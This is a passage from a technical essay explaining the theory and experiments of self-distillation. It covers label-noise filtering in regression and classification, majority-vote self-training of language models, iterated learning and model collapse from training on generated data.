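So far every student has learned from its teacher alone. If it also learns from the original labels, we can adjust the filter. Recall the imitation parameter $\xi$, which is the weight on the teacher's labels, with $1-\xi$ on the original ones. Write $a$ for the factor $d/(c+d)$ by which one fit shrinks a pattern. After one round of mixed training, the student reproduces a share

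$$a\,\big[(1-\xi) + \xi a\big]$$

of the pattern. At $\xi = 1$ this is $a^2$, the plain double shrinkage from before.

The formula also allows $\xi$ to be less than 0 or greater than 1. In the earlier example with $d = 10$ and $d = 0.1$, setting $\xi$ to 1.1 removes the weak pattern completely in one round and keeps 82% of the strong one. Setting it to −1 partly undoes the shrinkage. The teacher reproduces 91% of the strong pattern and 9% of the weak one, while the student reproduces 99% and 17%.

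Values of $\xi$ above 1 are useful when the labels are very noisy. If a label and the teacher disagree in that case, the label is probably wrong, and the student does best to move its prediction past the teacher's, away from the label. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning". They prove that the best $\xi$ rises with the amount of label noise, and they find that values above 1 worked better on several classification datasets in which they had corrupted 30% or 50% of the labels. With clean labels, learning from the teacher alone brought no gain.

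*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) varies $\xi$ from round to round. If the data vary in $r$ independent directions, all of different strengths, then $r$ rounds provide enough adjustable weights to set the filter separately for each direction. The filter can then keep a true pattern in a weak direction while removing a false one in a strong direction, which is impossible when students learn only from their teachers.

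The gain from repeated self-distillation can be large. On some problems where the truth lies along a single direction, $r$ rounds reduce the error to $\gamma^2/n$, where $r$ is the number of independent directions in the data, $\gamma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of examples. Ridge regression, which is a single fit with the best possible penalty, has an error of at least $0.98\,r\gamma^2/n$ on the same problems. A single round of self-distillation also does worse than $r$ rounds by a factor proportional to $r$, but the constant in that proof is only about 1/500, so the proof guarantees a gap only when $r$ exceeds about 500. But if all directions are equally strong, or the truth is spread evenly over them, no number of rounds beats well-tuned ridge regression.

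On real data the results were mixed. Self-distillation didn't help on a dataset of household appliance energy use. On a set of air-quality measurements, one round hardly reduced the squared error (from 2.01 to 1.99), but two rounds reduced it to 1.06, a 47% reduction. The best weights for the air-quality data were $\xi = -0.9$ in the first round and $-16.2$ in the second. Both are negative, so the student with the biggest gain was moving away from its teacher's predictions instead of imitating them.

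Pareek and colleagues calculated the best weights from the errors of a few trial students on a separate validation set, so the information about which patterns are true comes from the validation labels. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that further rounds never increase the error if the weights are optimal. This is consistent with the eventual decline that Mobahi and colleagues found, because optimal weights can make an unhelpful round do nothing.

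If the original labels are no longer available, a model's owner can still train a student on the teacher's predictions for new inputs and then average the two models' predictions. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, show that in ridge regression the best such average beats the teacher for almost every choice of penalties, whereas the student by itself can be much worse than the teacher. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the predictions of the teacher and the student. Their formula for the best weight on the student rearranges to

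$$\xi^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f_T)(f_S-f_T)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_S-f_T)^2\big]}$$

The denominator is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, which requires no labels to compute. The numerator measures whether the student departs from the teacher in the direction of the truth, so it depends on $y$. Dang and colleagues prove that unlabelled data and the teacher's outputs can't determine the best weight, but that a small labelled sample is enough to estimate it. The weight can even be negative, which means the best combination shifts the teacher's predictions away from the student's.

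A simpler remedy is to give the original labels the same share $\alpha$ of the weight in every round. *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves that this prevents the collapse to zero, and that infinitely many rounds give the same result as one fit with the penalty multiplied by $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the strong pattern in our example settles at 71% and the weak one at 2.4%. Someone who intends to repeat the procedure many times with a constant share could instead fit once with the higher penalty.

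Borup and Andersen also used validation labels to choose the best share for each round in a noisy sine-wave example, and found that one round of self-distillation was practically enough. In all of these schemes, the added labels correct only errors that they do not contain. If the same faulty instrument produced both the training and validation labels, even the best weights will preserve its fault.

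### When similar examples outvote a label

In classification, an example has a category instead of a numerical value, and we can picture the filter as a vote. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, studied classifiers that keep their features fixed and train only a final layer. They assume that two examples of the same class have similarity $c$ and two examples of different classes have a lower similarity $d$ (these letters now have a new meaning). For an example that came with the label $\hat y$, the model's output after $t$ fits, counting the first model as $t = 1$, is

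$$p^t\,(\text{its own label } \hat y) \;+\; (q^t - p^t)\,(\text{average label of its true class}) \;+\; (1-q^t)\,(\text{equal probabilities for all classes})$$

where $p$ and $q$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the larger. An example's own label thus loses influence fastest, and the average over its class takes over. If most fox photographs have the label "fox", this corrects the few that have the label "dog". Eventually the class average fades too, and the output approaches equal probabilities for every class. In the idealised formula the right class stays slightly ahead, but in practice a very small disturbance could then change the answer.

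The correction works only if the true label is more common in its class than any wrong label, by a margin of at least $1/((q/p)^t - 1)$. With the settings from one of the paper's examples (ten classes, $c = 0.02$ and $d = 0.01$), the required margin is 70 percentage points after three fits, 30 after five and 6 after ten. The margin shrinks more slowly when the classes resemble each other more. Raising $d$ to 0.015 increases the margin required after five fits from 30 points to 65. If examples of different classes are as similar as examples of the same class, $p$ equals $q$ and refitting does not average within classes.

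If a wrong label is the most common one, the same averaging spreads the error instead of correcting it. Suppose that 60% of the fox photographs are labeled "dog" and 40% are labeled correctly, and that dogs are mislabeled as foxes equally often. The first model reproduces these labels and is wrong about 60% of the foxes. According to the formula, with the same settings, the class average outweighs the correct labels too after six rounds of self-distillation, and the model is then wrong about every fox. The error rate rises from 60% to 100%, whereas in regression the misconception only became stronger relative to other patterns.

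Jeong and Chung confirmed this benefit on CIFAR-100, where test accuracy rose with the number of rounds even though they had corrupted at least 70% of the labels. They also tried replacing the repeated rounds with a single student trained on the teacher's two most likely labels, each with weight one half. In theory, this works whenever the true label is the most common one in its class, by any margin, but like repeated self-distillation it would fail if a wrong label were more common. In the experiments, it did better than repeated self-distillation when the noise was heaviest.

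Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, tested a popular explanation for why self-distillation works, which is that the teacher's probabilities contain "dark knowledge", such as that a certain dog looks a bit like a fox. They compared students trained on the teacher's full probabilities with students trained only on its top answer, a hard pseudo-label. All were linear classifiers, and the data was two overlapping clouds of points with some labels flipped. When no labels were flipped, so that dark knowledge was the only possible source of improvement, self-distillation reduced the error by less than 0.4%. With flipped labels and plenty of data, it helped much more, and hard pseudo-labels worked nearly as well as full probabilities. So most of the gain seems to come from the teacher's predictions correcting bad labels.

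The gain was largest for medium-sized datasets. A teacher trained on little data can't separate wrong labels from correct ones, and one trained on a lot is already so accurate that self-distillation can add little. The researchers saw part of this pattern when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped. Self-distillation improved the results by about 5% with a moderate amount of data and by almost nothing with a lot.

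Too many rounds can also hurt here. Takanami and colleagues calculated that when the penalty is very strong and there are too few examples for the amount of scatter in the data, endless rounds reduce the classifier to random guessing. Stopping when the classifier had extracted the most signal worked almost as well as tuning every setting of every round. Their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its results matched their simulations.

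They also found a systematic error that grows when one class is more common than the other. Successive rounds improved the angle of the boundary between the classes but moved its position further from the best one. A model whose boundary is far enough off puts nearly everything in the same class. Fixing the position after the first model largely solved the problem.

### How language models differ

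Several assumptions behind these results fail for language models. The students above start from scratch, and a penalty or a shortage of data pulls their weights towards zero, whereas a language model usually continues from its current weights. A linear student that started from its teacher's weights, with no penalty, would already fit the teacher's labels exactly, so its weights wouldn't change. Penalties such as weight decay restore some of the shrinkage, but a student that stops training early stays close to its teacher instead of close to zero. Both the removal of noise and the loss of true signal could therefore be much weaker than the formulas suggest.

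The noise also differs. In Wu and colleagues' model, random noise enters the labels once, at the start, and later teachers supply exact predictions. A language model that samples its answers adds new noise in every round. Training on the full next-token probabilities is closer to the theory, while always taking the most likely answer is closer to Takanami and colleagues' hard pseudo-labels.

All of these theories also assume fixed features, so two inputs that are similar in the first round remain equally similar in the last. Training a language model changes its internal representations, and therefore which questions it represents as similar. Wu and colleagues' open problems include nonlinear models and the reuse of the same data in every round, as is commonly done with prompts. Jeong and Chung's formula also relies on the approximation that the model's class probabilities stay nearly equal,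 whereas a language model often gives nearly all the probability to one token.

If the filter nevertheless works in roughly the same way for language models, a pattern's strength might correspond to how much of the training data supports it. A myth repeated on thousands of web pages would then survive many rounds, while a fact from a single page would fade along with the noise. This is only an analogy, since the theorems define strength by how much numerical inputs vary, and the equivalent for text is unclear.

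## Averaging a model with itself

Averaging several training runs removes the errors that differ from run to run, but each extra run costs money. Self-distillation might get part of the same benefit from one model. In linear regression, Pareek and colleagues attribute most of its gain to lower variance, which is also how averaging helps. A neural network could get this benefit in two ways. The student could start from new random weights, which would combine its own training run with its teacher's and should mainly reduce errors that vary between runs. Or the model could answer each question many times and learn from the majority answer, which should mainly reduce errors that vary between samples.

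### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained an image classifier (the teacher), then trained a network with the same architecture (the student) from a new random seed to match the teacher's output probabilities. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet students of all four sizes tested had error rates 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

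Further rounds added little. One network's error on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.69% to 16.62% after the first round, then was 16.44% after the second and 16.72% after the third. The method also worked on two small language models. It reduced the larger one's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 71.9 to 68.6. The language-model students had to train on the real text as well as on the teacher's probabilities.

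To find out what the students were learning from, the researchers shuffled the probabilities that the teacher gave to every class except its top choice. This preserved the teacher's confidence but removed the information about which other classes an image resembles, known as "dark knowledge". The CIFAR-100 students then beat their teachers by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 without shuffling. So much of the gain came from dark knowledge, which barely helped Takanami and colleagues' linear classifiers.

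Students may also beat their teachers simply because the teachers are badly trained. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) noticed that several well-known studies had used rather weak teachers, so they trained stronger ones, with better settings and randomly altered copies of the images. Their best teacher reached 97.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its student reached 97.40%. This small gain removes about one in twelve of the remaining errors and is larger than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-100 the gain was 2.5 points. In later rounds, accuracy mostly fluctuated. In one setting without the altered images, it went from 95.57% to 95.84%, then back to 95.60% and 95.59%.

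### What a new start adds

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain these gains with a theory they call "multi-view". Suppose you can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and a cat by its ears or its eyes. Four out of five photographs show both features, and the rest show only one.

A network starts from random weights, and chance determines which feature of each class it learns first, say wheels for cars and ears for cats. These two features are enough to classify 90% of the training photographs. Once the network classifies a photograph correctly and confidently, that photograph contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the network has little incentive to learn headlights or eyes. It memorises the remaining 10% from incidental details instead. It ends up classifying all the training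 photographs correctly but only 90% of new ones, because it fails on cars that show only headlights and cats that show only eyes.

A run with another seed might learn headlights and eyes. It would also score 90%, but it would fail on different photographs. An average over enough runs covers all four features and classifies everything correctly.

A student can learn a missing feature from a teacher's probabilities, even on photographs the student already classifies correctly. Some cars' headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, so a teacher that has learned eyes gives those cars a small probability of being a cat, which the hard label "car" leaves out. A student that recognises cats only by their ears can't reproduce this probability, so the loss pushes it to learn eyes.

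In the theorem about self-distillation, two networks first train separately on the same labels, starting from different random weights. One of them then trains further to match the other. Each has learned about half of the features, and because the two halves partly overlap, the networks together have about three quarters. Let $\mu$ be the share of images that show only one usable feature. A single network gets about half of these wrong, so its error is between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. After self-distillation, the error is at most $0.26\mu$. Averaging enough networks reduces it to $0.01\mu$ or less. The proof covers two-layer networks on idealised data with many classes.

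This only works if the student has features of its own. Language model students usually start from their teacher's weights, so they have no separate features to add. Fine-tuning with a new seed introduces some variety, but the student and teacher still share everything the model learned in pretraining.

The data must also offer several valid features for each class. Averaging networks with different seeds did not improve accuracy on artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions. Averaging did improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, where self-distillation achieved 29% to 70% of the gain from averaging ten networks, depending on the network.

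Under the theory's assumptions, every feature is genuine, so learning more of them can only help. A real teacher may also have learned a false feature, such as that wet tarmac means a car, and its probabilities would push the student to learn it too. A new start is therefore better at filling in what one run missed than at correcting what it wrongly learned. If most training photographs of cars show wet tarmac, every run may learn the false feature, making it a misconception that more new starts will not remove.

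Pham and colleagues doubt the theory because accuracy should keep rising if every student adds its own features to its teacher's. But the theory also implies that the gains shrink quickly. If each new start supplies half of the features that are still missing, the error falls from $\mu/2$ to $\mu/4$ and then $\mu/8$. After a first gain of 0.24 points, we should expect gains of 0.12 and then 0.06, which are hard to detect when repeated runs differ by about as much. In one of their settings, accuracy did rise in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. The second-round falls in other settings are harder to reconcile with the theory. Later students seem to add little of their own, since they resembled their teachers more closely with every round, and averaging successive students worked less well than averaging independently trained networks.

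Their alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the student's weights raise its loss less. On CIFAR-10, the first student was flatter than its teacher, and later students were no flatter than the first, which fits the accuracy results. But on a dataset of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% against 95.2%) despite being slightly less flat, so flatness can't be the full explanation either.

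### Voting over one model's samples

Language models are rarely retrained from scratch, so most attempts to average one with itself use votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%. In a majority vote over 25 sampled answers, the right answer wins about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time on another question, the right answer wins about 15% of the time. A student trained on the winning answers becomes more confident in both cases. After a second round of 25 votes, it gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time on the first question and less than 0.1% of the time on the second.

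The average score can hide this. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of 30 harder ones scores 54 on average. Training it on its majority answers raises the score to 64 after one round and eventually to 70, but the number of harder questions it gets right falls from an average of 12 to zero.

When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, a vote over enough samples will select the right answer, even though the model is usually wrong. A wrong answer that the model gives 30% of the time can win in the same way.

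Lowering the sampling temperature to $1/b$ has much the same effect as a vote:

$$p_b(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\,b}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\,b}}$$

For the model with a 60/40 split, a vote among 25 answers is equivalent to a $b$ of about 4.2. The exponents multiply over repeated rounds, so three rounds at $b = 2$ have the same effect as one round at $b = 8$ and turn the 60/40 split into 96/4.

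### Sharpening as self-improvement

Training a model on its own outputs can't create information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it can still improve the model, because some of what a model has learned is hard to get out of it. A program can easily compute the probability a model assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder, and can be intractable, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. If the most probable answers also tend to be the best ones, then training the model to produce them directly, which the paper calls sharpening, makes the search unnecessary.

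They analyse two ways to do it. In the first, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and the student is trained on the one with the highest probability under the model. The second is reinforcement learning, where the reward is the answer's log-probability under the original model and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the student close to that model. Its ideal result is the formula above with $b = 1 + 1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty sharpens more.

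Sharpening by sampling requires the model's most probable answer, $y^\star$, to appear among the samples. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of $1/p(y^\star \mid x)$. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples to appear once.

The theorems are about reaching the most probable answer, and whether that answer is correct has to be tested by experiment. Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. On mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones.

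Sharpening whole texts can also have a different effect from sharpening final answers. Suppose a model reaches the right result by sixty different derivations, each with a probability of 1%, and a wrong result by one stock derivation with a probability of 10% and thirty others with 1% each. A vote on results favours the right one by 60 to 40. But if we square the probabilities of the texts and rescale them, the right result drops from 60% to 32%, because squaring favours the stock derivation, which is the most probable single text.

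### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote as a reward. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. As training continues, new votes come from the latest weights. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers.

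The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on the science questions in GPQA. Each model trained on each set separately.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
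| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The one fall in the table is what we would expect from the voting example. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that scores 29% is hardly better than guessing, and its majority answer is probably wrong on many questions. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

Zuo and colleagues found that models trained on their own majority votes can become more accurate than the original votes. This couldn't happen if training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately. When a small Qwen model trained on a third set of mathematics problems, its votes and its single answers both became more accurate. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others. This is probably because the model uses the same weights for all questions, so strengthening a method on questions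 where the vote is right can change the majority answer on other questions. Training on votes can therefore correct some errors that the model makes in most of its samples, as long as it usually gets related questions right.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with context-conditioned self-distillation. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. If at least half reach the same answer, the teacher gets one of the solutions that agree in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the solutions that disagree. Without extended reasoning, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 49.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B. With the same number of samples, the method from *TTRL* improved the smaller model by 0.8 points and did not improve the larger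 one.

With extended reasoning, both models started at around 75% and gained only about two points. The exact size of all these gains is uncertain because the researchers trained with only one seed and reported the best of six checkpoints on the same benchmarks. The teacher needed to see the full solution. When it saw only the majority's final answer, the student ended up worse than it was before training.

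### When the majority is wrong

Li and colleagues checked the votes on 64 of their training problems and found that 13.3% of the majority answers that passed the threshold were wrong. Training still raised average accuracy, but they did not measure the effect of training on deliberately wrong votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer can earn the reward and gain a larger share of the vote from round to round. Checking answers with a tool can overturn the false majority, but then the correction does not come from the model alone.

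Many of the rewards can be right even when the label is wrong. Suppose 30% of the samples give the same wrong answer, 20% give the right answer, and the other 50% are scattered over many other wrong answers. The scattered answers correctly get a reward of zero, so half of all rewards are correct. But the right answer also gets zero, and training moves probability from it to the most common wrong answer.

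If all the samples agree, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Li and colleagues' method also skips such questions. Voting therefore neither corrects nor directly reinforces a misconception that the model repeats every time, though training on other questions may still affect it. Voting does harm on questions where the model is sometimes right but more often gives the same wrong answer, because it removes correct answers that the model could still produce.

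One remedy is to trust only large majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, so its method rewards an answer only if it meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out others. But requiring too much agreement can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues varied the agreement required from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 58.6% at a threshold of 30%, 57.1% at 50% and only 44.4% at 90%, hardly better than without training. This is probably because a large majority leaves few disagreeing solutions to learn from.

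A large majority can also be wrong, as Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors show. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for this reason and because it ignores everything about the samples except the most common answer. Using the whole distribution of answers could preserve a correct minority answer for longer, but it can't show that the answer is correct, because the distribution comes from the same model.

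Some methods look for agreement between a model's answers to different versions of a question instead of between repeated samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as another source of reward. This check should expose answers that depend on the wording, but it will also miss an error the model makes under every wording.

A model rewarded for agreement can also earn the full reward while ignoring the questions. If it answered "7" to everything, it would agree with itself perfectly. The same 2026 paper cites several reports of this kind of training failing or collapsing, and links the reliability of a vote to the question and to how many answers the model samples.

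Collapse can also come from the choice of loss, not only from bad votes. Li and colleagues normally trained with forward KL, but when they tried reverse KL, the model gradually lost the ability to stop writing. Its solutions grew from an average of 2,700 characters at step 25 to the length limit of 99,000 at step 125, and the share with a readable final answer fell from 99% to 33%. Many repeated a phrase or a bracket until they reached the limit. Forward KL with the same voting procedure caused no such collapse, so the choice of loss must have been at least part of the cause.

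## Where many rounds of self-training lead

Most self-distillation experiments stop after a few rounds. A theory from research on how languages change can help predict where a longer series would lead. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way. In this process, which cognitive scientists call *iterated learning*, each learner sees examples from the previous learner, guesses the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next. Self-distillation with a fresh start in every round has the same structure.

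### Chains that return to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule. The learners share a prior $P(h)$, the probability they give to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any examples. After a learner sees examples $d$, its posterior $P(h \mid d)$ is proportional to $P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$. The learner then chooses one hypothesis to teach from. A sampler chooses each hypothesis with its posterior probability, while a maximiser always chooses the most probable one.

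A chain of samplers converges to the prior. After enough steps, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed. To see why, suppose the teachers' hypotheses already follow the prior. Their examples then occur with overall probability $P(d)$, and the share of pupils who choose $h$ is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)\sum_d P(d \mid h) = P(h)$$

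so the pupils' hypotheses follow the prior too. Other starting points lead to the same result, provided that misleading examples can eventually carry the chain from any hypothesis to any other. The first teacher's belief enters the chain only once, whereas the prior affects every learner.

Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 0.7 and hypothesis B has a prior of 0.3. Each learner sees one example, which points to the teacher's hypothesis with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4. An example that points to A raises the learner's probability for A to 0.42/0.54, or 78%. An example that points to B lowers it to 0.28/0.46, or 61%. The learner then samples its own hypothesis from these updated probabilities. If the first teacher holds B, the first learner chooses A with probability 0.4 × 78% + 0.6 × 61%, or about 68%. If the first teacher holds A, that probability is 71%. From the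 second learner on, the probability of choosing A is about 70% whichever hypothesis the first teacher held.

Maximisers exaggerate the prior here. Even when the example points to B, a maximiser chooses A, because 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 exceeds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so every learner after the first teacher holds A. With three examples each, a maximiser chooses B only if all three point to B, and in the long run learners hold A 92% of the time. But maximising doesn't always strengthen the prior. If a single example pointed to the teacher's hypothesis 80% of the time, a maximiser would always follow it, and in the long run learners would hold each hypothesis half the time. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that many different priors can lead maximisers to the same outcome.

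The theory suggests that repeated self-distillation will remove a quirk the prior does not support, but will let a misconception the prior favours become dominant. If B is an accident of the first model's training, it soon disappears from the chain. It disappears just as fast if B is true and A is a misconception the prior favours, so starting with a correct teacher makes no difference in the long run.

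### How much data each learner sees

This process is slower when each learner sees more examples. In the example, one round removes 97% of the difference that the first sampler's teacher made. With a hundred examples per learner, removing half the difference takes about ten rounds, and with a thousand it takes more than a billion rounds. This is why a student with plenty of data can inherit its teacher's accidental errors, as the students of the run that answers 12 did, even though, by the theorem, a long enough chain will lose them.

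Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain of learners can preserve what the first teacher taught if the training sessions grow slightly and steadily longer. Longer sessions make each learner less likely to switch hypotheses by mistake. If that probability falls fast enough, the chain switches only a finite number of times, however long it runs. The chain therefore preserves the first teacher's mistakes too.

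Experiments with people support the basic prediction. Kalish (2007) had participants learn a mathematical function in chains, each person learning from the one before, and the chains converged to the participants' biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that these chains reached a rising straight line within one to four steps, whatever function the first person had learned.

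Chains of neural networks can behave in a similar way without using Bayes' rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation of 300 generations with ten small networks in each. The networks learned meanings for words like "most", and learned monotone ones more easily. "At least three" is monotone because adding more of the things it counts can't make it false, whereas "exactly three" is not. Starting from random meanings, the chain produced monotone ones.

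### Language models as learners in a chain

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to language models. They argue that a model adding to a list of examples in its prompt acts as a maximiser, as if it first settled on the most probable hypothesis about the list. They prove that a long chain of such learners with a shared prior ends with all its probability on one hypothesis, a peak of the prior. The peak may be local, meaning more probable than similar hypotheses but not the most probable of all. If a filter between rounds rules out some hypotheses, the chain ends at a peak among those that remain.

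The two-hypothesis chain suggests that this result is more a tendency than a guarantee. With a hundred examples per learner, maximisers hold A about 81% of the time in the long run, but they keep switching between the two hypotheses. The proof assumes that each learner's examples represent its hypothesis well, so it excludes the unrepresentative samples that cause these switches.

In one experiment, Ren and colleagues had models infer which objects turn on a light, then write new examples for the next round. They named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more likely to conclude that the screen does not turn on the light, although the true rule left its effect undetermined. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, five of six versions of this hint led the models, over successive rounds, to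 near certainty in the false conclusion. Stronger evidence made this less common.

A chain's rules can also stop fitting the examples it began with. In a related test, the final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of only 4.8 of the eight examples that the first learner had seen. Checking each round's rule against those original examples, as well as using what the chain had passed on, raised the average to 7.0 when the model did the checking and 7.7 when a separate program did.

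These experiments changed prompts without changing the model's weights. To test the effect of training, Ren and colleagues put Llama-2-7B through repeated rounds of preference training with DPO. In each round the model wrote several answers, and another language model acted as judge, ranking them by helpfulness to pick the chosen and rejected ones. The answers grew much longer than those of the starting model or of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their win rate against the starting model also rose. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but demanding very short answers made the model much less helpful.

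Ren and colleagues interpret this as amplification of a bias the model already had. However, language models that act as judges often favour longer answers, so the judge's preference could explain much of the growth. Changing the judge's instructions changed the lengths, which also fits this explanation. Separating the two causes would require a version of the experiment in which the ranking was unrelated to length.

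### Where the theory stops applying

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training before a model has fully learned its data. It is also unclear whether a trained model is closer to a sampler or a maximiser. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixed opinions and found that their answers were more lopsided than the data, which is a step towards maximising. The effect was weaker when training ended with reinforcement learning that compares sampled answers than when it ended with DPO. However, these results cover a single sequence of training stages rather than a chain of self-training rounds.

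Ren and colleagues note that large training sets slow the chain down, which weakens the prediction. The theorems also apply only when learners share a prior, as they do when each one starts fresh. In continual training, each learner starts from weights that already contain the previous learner's conclusions, so the prior changes and need not pull the chain back to a fixed point. Biases still grew when Ren and colleagues alternated between models from different companies, but *Iterated Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the general effect of mixing learners with different biases as an open question.

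Real filters, such as a reward or a ranking, shift probability between answers instead of ruling hypotheses out as the theory's filters do, and they can add a bias of their own. Biases also don't always grow. Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on their predecessors' text and found that most traits persisted or faded.

### How rare content disappears

A chain can lose information even if its learners have no bias. As with the 60/40 model, an answer that is missing from one round's samples cannot reappear in later rounds. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages of model collapse. The model first loses the tails of its distribution, meaning rare content, and then converges to a narrow distribution that barely resembles the original. Finite samples and imperfect fitting both contribute.

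Finite sampling alone can eliminate rare outputs. Suppose a statement makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and each new model learns perfectly from a thousand samples of the previous one. The statement has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues, the model eventually produces only one output, and the probability that any given output is the one that remains equals its original share.

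This process removes rare errors and rare truths alike, because an output's chance of disappearing depends on how often the model produces it, not on whether it is true. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 99% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 1%. On a second question, it repeats a myth 99% of the time and answers correctly 1%. In the long run, the model will probably give only the common answer to each question, losing an error on the first and a truth on the second. But each rare answer has a 1% chance of taking over instead, so expected accuracy stays at 99% on the first question and 1% on the second, even though the answers become less varied.

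Whether losing rare content helps then depends on what that content is. For well-known questions, most rare answers are probably slips, so losing them makes the model more reliable. But many facts concern obscure people, places and events, and each of those facts is rare in the model's output. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites findings that collapse cuts off the tail of rare content instead of thinning it evenly. It also cites findings that language models can remain fluent while their facts get worse, so a reader might not notice the loss.

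Real chains also add new errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. In each later round, they fine-tuned the same starting model on text generated by the previous version. Later versions produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, the first version trained on generated text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so sampling noise can't explain all of the lost variety. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor.

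### Collapse in larger models

Guo and colleagues tested iterated learning on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral. They ran ten rounds with 50,000 generated passages each, starting every round from the original weights. As the theory predicts, rare forms disappeared before common ones, and verbs became more regular. Here too, a chain can replace something rare and correct with a common pattern, as when "strove" becomes "strived". Part of the loss probably came from the sampling settings, because they used a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least likely tokens.

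They also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the initial text was perfectly regular, the score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so removing irregularities can't fully explain the rise. A larger model scored the passages on tests of whether a reader could recover and summarise their content. Discarding the lowest-scoring 30% sustained the structure, but discarding a random 30% did not prevent the decline.

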